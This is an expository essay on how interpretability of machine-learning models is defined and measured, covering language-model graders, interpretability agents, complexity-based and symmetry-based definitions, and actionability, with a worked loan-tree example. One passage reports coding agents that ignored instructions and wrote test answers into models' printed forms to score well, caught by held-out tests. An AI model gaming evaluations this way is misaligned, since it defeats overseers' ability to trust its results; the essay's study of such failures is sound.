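Language models do agree quite well with people on a narrower task. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had agents describe components of small networks for which the researchers already knew the correct descriptions. Two people and two language models then judged 68 of the agents' descriptions against the correct ones. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between the people and the language models. For descriptions of a network's whole task, the figures were 0.96 and 0.80. Because language models sometimes favour text they wrote themselves, Khan and colleagues always took the lower of the two models' scores.

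These judges only had to decide whether a description matched a known answer. Two judges can agree that a description is correct even if most people would find it hard to use. To find out whether the agent interpretability score predicts human understanding, researchers would have to give people the same printed models and questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this kind of design for language models' explanations of their own answers, with both people and language models trying to predict what a model will do. Zimmermann and colleagues checked their automated score for vision networks against human answers, but no one has yet done this for Singh's score.

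### Changing the grader

The researchers also tested other language models in GPT-4o's place. When GPT-5.4 answered the questions for 41 of the models, its scores correlated at 0.83 with GPT-4o's. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and slightly different instructions, the correlation was 0.85. GPT-5.4's scores were mostly lower than GPT-4o's, and Haiku's were mostly higher.

The overall pattern held, but some models' scores changed a lot. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, the scores for TabPFN and the explainable boosting machine fell to nearly zero, while those for some simple decision trees rose. Singh and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when a model's printed form lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. TabPFN's original score of 0.17 may therefore have come mostly from lucky guesses. The drop for the explainable boosting machine suggests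 that its printed form was incomplete, and a fuller one might have scored much better.

With GPT-5.4 as the grader, HingeEBM fell to 0.50, while ordinary least squares still scored 0.69 in a separate run. The stronger grader therefore seems to reverse the order of these two models, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of which tests it used for the 0.50. The coding agent also favoured different kinds of models when it designed them for GPT-5.4 from the start, mostly regularised linear models and compact trees.

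A stronger grader might make the score less useful. If a language model could carry out any calculation without mistakes, every model that can be printed in full, even a neural network with millions of coefficients, would pass nearly every test. The score would no longer distinguish models that people can follow from those they can't. To stand in for people, the grader needs roughly the same limits as people, and newer language models may move further from those limits.

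### Passing without understanding the model

Some of the new models were tuned to the test more crudely. The coding agents were instructed not to write answers into the models' printed forms, but some did so anyway, most often Codex at its highest effort setting. The resulting models did well on the 43 tests available during design and much worse on the other 157.

The held-out tests exposed this cheating, which is a strong point of the study. Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores after excluding the models whose scores had dropped most, but this exclusion would tend to raise the correlation. Held-out questions also can't detect subtler tuning, such as a layout that suits language models but not people.

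A language model may also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifiers were wrong on half of the cases, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, even without explanations or examples of a classifier's outputs. A score of 0.7 requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Many of the same texts probably misled both the language models and the classifiers.

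Adding explanations changed few predictions. When the classifier had to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another with words such as "scholarship" and "professor". The average score was 0.712 with either method. Three of the four language models benefited slightly from explanations, but the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern, so the results also depended on which model was the grader.

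Researchers can try to force a language model to use the explanations by replacing category names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested this with a sham explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for. It beat every real method, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including a sham explanation of this kind, testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and using several language models. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in the data that researchers use to score descriptions of neurons and features.

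At least one kind of superficial appeal, fluent prose, seems not to work on language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) had a language model predict another model's answers using different explanations. Rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose improved the predictions only very slightly, while plain templates that presented whole sentences of evidence helped substantially more. As a further safeguard, Singh's tests use synthetic data, so the grader can't answer from knowledge of dentists or film reviews.

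### When the agent already knows the answer

Language models can also do the research itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on the components of a smaller language model and describes what each one does. For six tasks, they compared its descriptions with explanations published by human experts. A second language model, GPT-5, matched the agent's descriptions to the experts' explanations.

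The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but the comparison was unreliable. In one task, the smaller model has to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about the published analysis of this task, it listed the components and their roles from memory. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the analysis. When the agent matched the experts, it might therefore have been reproducing their paper.

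To see how much memory contributed, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results. The agent's accuracy hardly changed until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. So the agent used the results, although memory may have helped it when the noise was moderate.

The experts' answers were not always reliable either. One published analysis described a component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 new examples, the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described this component more accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts. The comparison also did not measure how the agent reached its answers. A language model given a fixed set of results all at once did about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments.

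Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no expert answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their coefficients should barely change the network's output. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether a proposed grouping puts interchangeable components together. For the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. The score tests whether the grouping is faithful to the network, but not whether a person can understand the descriptions that go with it.

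### Learning about a model by talking to it

Language models can also take the role of teacher, with a person as the student. Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt et al., 2025) that language models should help people understand them through conversation. Agentic interpretability differs from Singh's interpretability to agents, despite the similar name, because a human still has to understand the model.

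In Kim and colleagues' proposal, the language model tracks what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to decide what to explain next. The person would gradually learn to predict what the model will do. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess program that introduces one of its own strategies through puzzles suited to a particular player, answers the player's questions and adjusts the next puzzle in response. They present this as a direction for research and report no experiments of their own.

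They admit that conversation is a poor way to get a complete account of a model, and that a deceptive model could mislead the person questioning it. For high-stakes safety work, they think methods that inspect a model's internals may be more suitable. They also suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers would change parts of a network while questioning it, and compare its explanations with the effects of the changes.

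Evaluation is difficult because the person's replies are part of the method. In Slack's experiment, the researchers could give everyone the same kinds of worksheets. In a conversation, each reply affects the next explanation, so two people who start with the same question may receive very different explanations. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". It makes results hard to reproduce and the effect of any one change hard to isolate. If people learned more about one language model than about another, the cause might be the model itself, how well it taught or the questions people asked.

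Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people while developing a method, because this is fast and cheap. The final test would still involve people. After the conversation, the chess player could try to recognise the program's strategy in new positions, and researchers could compare the answers with the program's own. If the program couldn't provide the right answers, they could check whether the player's rating improved.

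## Proposed replacements for the definition

Kim and colleagues still require a person to understand the model, as the 2017 definition does. Other researchers want to replace or sharpen the definition, mostly because it doesn't specify what to calculate or how to design a model. Their proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same two models.

The first model is the original loan tree. Its three questions are now features that are 1 for yes and 0 for no: "missed payments" (two or more), "high income" (at least 40,000) and "low debt" (below 5,000). The tree approves a loan if "missed payments" is 0 and at least one of the other two features is 1.

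The second is a small neural network with two units:

unit 1 = high income − missed payments, or 0 if the result is negative

unit 2 = low debt − missed payments, or 0 if the result is negative

The network approves the loan if the two units add up to at least 1. Only eight combinations of features are possible, and both models approve the same three. A network trained on data would have less tidy coefficients, but anyone can check this one by hand.

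### Questions a computer can answer quickly

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) wanted a formal way to test common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. They compared model classes by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions. We can ask three of their questions about the applicant with an income of 32,000, a debt of 8,000 and one missed payment. All three of her features are 0, and both models refuse her.

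- How few features would have to change to reverse the decision? One, since either a high income or a low debt would be enough.
- What is the smallest set of her features that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? Two, because an applicant with neither a high income nor a low debt always gets a refusal. Barceló and colleagues call such a set a sufficient reason.
- If we fix some features, how many combinations of the others lead to an approval? With missed payments fixed at 0, three out of four do.

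For the two loan models, we can answer all of these questions by listing the eight combinations. But each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. With 100 features, a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years, so it matters whether there is a faster method.

Some model classes have a shortcut for finding the smallest change that reverses a decision. In a decision tree, a program can work upwards from the outcomes, visiting each node once and recording at each question the fewest changes that would lead to the opposite decision. In a linear model, it can rank the features by how strongly they support the current decision and change the strongest first. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for neural networks, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

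Barceló and colleagues call one class strictly more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question belongs to an easier category of problems for that class. They proved the following results, where "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size:

| Question | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Quick | Quick | Hard |
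| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Quick | Harder still |
| Is this reason sufficient? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| Number of approvals | Quick | Hard | Hard |

"Hard" means no quick method for solving the problem exists unless some widely held assumptions are false. "Harder still" means the problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could instantly solve problems like finding the smallest change in a network.

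Every question is easier to answer for trees than for neural networks, and all but the last are easier for linear models than for networks. For the last question, a program can quickly estimate the number of approvals to any chosen precision for a linear model, but probably not for a network. Trees are easier than linear models on one question and harder on another, so neither ranks above the other overall.

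Depth also seems to matter. Under a further assumption, and with a limit on the number of digits in the coefficients, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. The result doesn't show whether the problem is easier with six layers than with seven.

This approach can compare model classes, which counts of nodes and coefficients cannot do. But it doesn't produce a number, and it doesn't rank the small tree against the small network, because its results describe how the computation needed to answer questions grows with model size. For models this small, a computer can answer every question immediately.

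A method that is quick for a computer may also be slow for a person. Working through the bank's 2,047-node tree to find the smallest change counts as quick, although it could take a clerk hours. And the answer may be hard to use. A program might find a linear model's smallest sufficient reason in a fraction of a second, but if the reason includes 40 features, few applicants will understand it.

The choice of questions also depends on the human reader. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on the questions they chose, and that they studied only questions about single decisions and only the worst cases. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to a model's overall logic, again for trees, linear models and neural networks. Later papers, including *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and *Additive Models Explained* (2025), apply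 it to other classes of model.

### Structure without subject knowledge

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* bases interpretability on a model's form and uses the separate term "explainability" for how well people can connect the model to what they know about the subject. It gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, which would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value, because the formula would have the same form. A value of zero is an exception, since it can make part of a formula disappear.

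By this definition, raising the income limit in the loan tree from 40,000 to 60,000 would not affect its interpretability. Swapping the two outcomes of the debt question wouldn't either, although the tree would then refuse some people because their debts were low. The swapped tree would be less explainable, because it would contradict what loan officers know about lending. Freitas used "comprehensibility" for both properties, so his objection to judging models by size remains, but it now applies to explainability.

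Physicists already use models that have one property without the other. For example, cosmologists describe the density of dark-matter haloes with formulas whose parameters they often fit to simulations. They know how each parameter changes the density curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

The physics paper ranks types of models from least to most interpretable: secret proprietary models, neural networks, simpler methods such as ensembles of trees, and formulas with few parameters. It rates neural networks low mainly because they can have millions of parameters. But the small loan network has only eleven coefficients, four of which are zero, so its type is a poor guide to its form.

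The ranking covers different model classes, but the physicists who proposed it say it is subjective because the designer or user decides what they can interpret. So their definition doesn't depend on a person's knowledge of lending or physics, but it still depends on the person's ability to follow a formula. They also give no way to calculate a score.

### Two paths to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, keep the human in the definition but state it mathematically. They start from the idea that a model is interpretable if a user can correctly predict its outputs, and call their version inference equivariance. It compares two paths from an input to an answer in the user's own words:

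1. Run the model on the input, then translate its output into words.
2. Translate the input into words, then have the user work out the answer.

Suppose the small network receives (0, 0, 0). On the first path, it outputs 0, which means "refused". On the second path, a loan officer reads that the applicant has fewer than two missed payments, an income below 40,000 and debt of at least 5,000, and predicts a refusal. The paths agree for this applicant. If they agree for all eight combinations of features, the network is completely interpretable to that officer.

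Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, because someone could find a suitable translation and learn to predict it, as scientists do with nature. They also conclude that interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees. For example, an officer who has forgotten that missed payments matter, and predicts an approval for anyone with a high income or a low debt, would be right for five of the eight combinations.

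Unlike the previous two proposals, this one suggests a numerical score. The officer's could be 5/8, or 62.5%. Since every model has inputs and outputs, we could compare her scores on models of different classes. But the score depends on how we weight the combinations. If only one applicant in 20 has missed two or more payments, she will be right about at least 95% of actual applicants. In practice the score comes from a forward simulation test, so it has the same limits as the experiments by Slack and colleagues.

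The tree and the network make the same decisions, so they also get the same score if the officer sees only translated inputs and outputs. If she can read the models and finds one easier to follow, the scores may differ, but then they again depend on how the models are displayed.

There are usually too many possible inputs to check them all. For an image of 100 black-or-white pixels, the table of inputs would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. The observable universe is usually thought to contain far more atoms than that, about 10⁸⁰, though Barbiero and colleagues write that it contains fewer.

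### The other three symmetries

In a follow-up paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) describe being able to predict a model as "essential (but not enough)". They call inference equivariance a symmetry, meaning that a structure stays the same under a transformation, and add three more. They require a model to satisfy all four to be interpretable to a given user.

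Information invariance requires the model to keep only what matters for its task. For the loan tree, an applicant's exact income doesn't matter once we know whether it is at least 40,000. Replacing the three original amounts with yes-or-no answers discards much information without changing any decision, and leaves only eight cases to check. Barbiero and colleagues say sparsity is desirable because it helps a model meet this requirement, which gives the old preference for small models a new justification. They reject ordinary feature attribution methods like LIME and SHAP because these work with the original inputs and don't guarantee a shorter list of relevant ones.

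The next requirement, concept-closure invariance, is that a translation must refer to the same things as the original. In their example, translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" (one) is not. If the bank's program set "low debt" to 1 for any debt below 50,000, while its clerks took it to mean below 5,000, neither the tree nor the network would satisfy this requirement. A decision tree that tests individual pixels doesn't satisfy it either, however short it is, because people have no concept for the brightness of one pixel.

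Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give an example with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The model tends to answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. A student who can reason only with weighted sums can't predict it, because if each input raises the score on its own, both together must raise it further. A researcher can also reason with a term that is zero until both inputs are 1, and can use it to bring the score back down:

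score = first input + second input − 2 × (first input + second input − 1, or 0 if this is negative)

This gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible inputs, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. The researcher's extra term is what a unit in a neural network computes, so by this definition some small networks are interpretable to people who can think this way.

Even the student could predict both loan models. Their decisions match a weighted sum that approves an applicant if

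high income + low debt − 2 × missed payments

is at least 1. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model mathematically by the outputs it gives for each input, so the tree and the network seem to count as the same model, and one can't be more interpretable than the other. The result could differ if we treated the network's two units as variables, since these would also have to match human concepts. Here they do. Unit 1 is 1 only for applicants with a high income and fewer than two missed payments, which is easy to put into words. In larger networks, many units have no such description.

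Barbiero and colleagues say that researchers can test how well a model satisfies each symmetry, but they don't say how to combine the results into a single score. A model that people predict very well but that includes irrelevant information might therefore rank above or below one that people predict less well but that leaves such information out.

The requirements can also move the difficulty to another part of a system. In the 2025 paper, three checks on concepts such as "red" replace 32 × 32 checks on pixels. The checks apply to every image with the same concepts, but a separate part of the system, which may be a large neural network, has to detect those concepts. A bank could use one network to extract the three loan features from scanned applications and pass them to the tree. An officer could then predict the tree's decisions perfectly but would not know when the network would misread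 a form.

### Can a definition be precise and miss understanding?

A clerk could memorise the decisions for all eight combinations and predict both models perfectly without knowing the rule. If she confused the columns for high income and low debt, she would still predict every decision correctly, because the two features have the same effect on the decision, but she would be wrong about why many applicants got their loans.

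In 2025, Barbiero and colleagues discussed a similar case, where the two paths agree even though the labels for "zero" and "one" have the wrong meanings. They call this a reasoning shortcut and say that researchers need further information to choose the right translation. Concept-closure invariance rules out the clerk's mistake if someone checks her labels against real applicants.

They propose structural invariance to address the problem of memorising. They accept that correct predictions don't show that a user understands a model's internal behaviour, so they also require the model to have a form the user can reason with. This is reasonable, and a user who satisfies it should be able to predict new cases, but they may still not fully understand how the model works. For example, someone who uses the weighted sum above knows exactly what the loan network will do, but may not know that it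 has two units.

Barbiero and colleagues also respond to Murphy, who claimed in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. They reply that the lack of formal foundations has created much of the field's confusion, and that three of the four symmetries refer explicitly to a human user, so a universal definition can still give different results for different people. They assume that the forms a particular user can reason about are already known, and don't explain how to identify them. The definition organises the argument from subjectivity clearly but doesn't remove it, because researchers would have to identify these forms by testing people, and the time limits and displays they chose would affect the results.

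Barceló and colleagues claim less for their definition, which they say is not necessarily the right one. They write that most definitions of interpretability depend on humans in a subjective way, and they studied whether a formal notion agrees with common beliefs about this subjective concept. It mostly does, but that is limited evidence that the notion captures understanding, because nobody had shown that the beliefs were true. Slack's experiment supports the beliefs clearly for trees but less clearly for linear models.

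### Judging models by what people want from them

People who want interpretability for some further purpose could also measure whether they have achieved that purpose. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that such purposes can be pursued without interpretability. For example, a bank that wants an interpretable model to avoid discrimination could compare how often the model refuses men and women with similar finances. This comparison would produce a number without anyone having to read the model, and it would work for any model class.

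*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), a paper on machine learning in healthcare, describes a related position that focuses on whether models are reliable rather than whether they are opaque. Its supporters want medicine to judge models by the same standards of evidence as other treatments. Regulators can approve a drug because trials show that it works, even if nobody fully knows how, so supporters argue that some opacity in a model is acceptable too.

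The loan tree and the loan network work equally well for any purpose that depends only on outputs, and a bank's purpose is often of this kind. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to think of the test. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted interpretability for goals that people had failed to write down in full, and Lipton's pneumonia model shows why. A hospital that had never suspected a problem with asthma patients would have had no reason to test for one. A human reader is still needed to notice, by reading the model, which test is missing.

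Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, keep the aim of understanding models but want to judge research by what people can do with the results. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings about a model lead people pursuing some goal outside interpretability to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

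Actionability comes in degrees along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A report that the loan tree "could inform fairer lending" would score low on both. A recommendation to raise the debt limit from 5,000 to 7,000 would be concrete, but the bank would have to try it to validate it. The same recommendation would work for the loan network, since both models receive the "low debt" feature.

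Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare such actions with simpler alternatives. Suppose the new limit reduced the share of good borrowers the bank refuses from 12% to 9%. If retraining the tree on newer records achieved the same result, the bank would have gained nothing by having someone read the tree. Orgad and colleagues cite the benchmark AxBench, in which changing a language model's instructions or training it further often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

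These comparisons can score a piece of research, but not the model it studies. They could rank two models only indirectly, for instance by giving the same analysts equal time with each and counting the useful corrections they found. The ranking would then depend on the analysts' skill and on how many faults each model had. A model that was easy to understand but had no faults would give them nothing to correct.

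Success at a task is also different from understanding. An engineer might find a useful correction by luck, and the participants who could simulate the apartment model best did not use it better. Orgad and colleagues include understandability as a separate criterion, independent of faithfulness, because people are unlikely to act on an explanation they can't follow, even if it is correct. For work that affects users' decisions, they recommend testing whether explanations improve people's performance, which usually requires human trials.

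Some researchers object that nobody can predict which discoveries will become useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is valuable, and say that actionability should be a common criterion but not a requirement for every study. This seems right, but it means actionability can't replace the definition of interpretability, because researchers who learn something true about a network make it easier to understand even if nobody has a use for the discovery yet.

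### What the analyst can inspect and what the applicant understands

Most of these proposals refer to one kind of reader, but an explanation can involve two. An applicant refused by a bank rarely sees the model. Someone at the bank examines it and writes to her. *GFGE*, a general framework for generating explanations (Zhong, 2026), separates these two steps. An analyst interprets the data, the model and its outputs, then gives an account to a recipient, who has to interpret that account.

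Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make it understandable. The first definition applies separately to models and to explanations. A model's interpretability concerns how well an observer, usually the analyst, understands its relevant mechanisms, while an explanation's interpretability concerns how well the recipient understands what the analyst tells her.

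The two loan models may differ in the first respect but not in the second. An analyst will probably find the tree easier to read than the network, but could write the same letter about either: "We refused your application because your income is below 40,000 and your debt is 5,000 or more." The applicant would find the two explanations equally interpretable because they are identical. An analyst could also understand a model perfectly but write a letter so full of technical terms that the applicant can't understand it.

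Zhong also proposes recording the source, assumptions and limitations of each claim in an explanation. Reading the rule directly from the tree would count as interpreting the model, while searching for changes that would reverse the decision would count as post-hoc analysis, even if the search used the same tree. The record also has to show where necessary evidence is missing. For example, the bank might find that the applicant would get the loan if she earned 8,000 more, but have no evidence that she could. Its advice would be true of both models but would not answer her question about what to do.

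The framework doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct, useful or understood. Zhong describes the definitions as relative to the observer and says they are not "measurement scales", because what counts as meaningful depends on a person's task and background. The framework therefore doesn't score or rank model classes. To get a score or ranking, the bank would have to test its analysts on the models and its applicants on the letters. Analysts might do much better with the tree than with the network, while applicants did equally well with letters based on either model.
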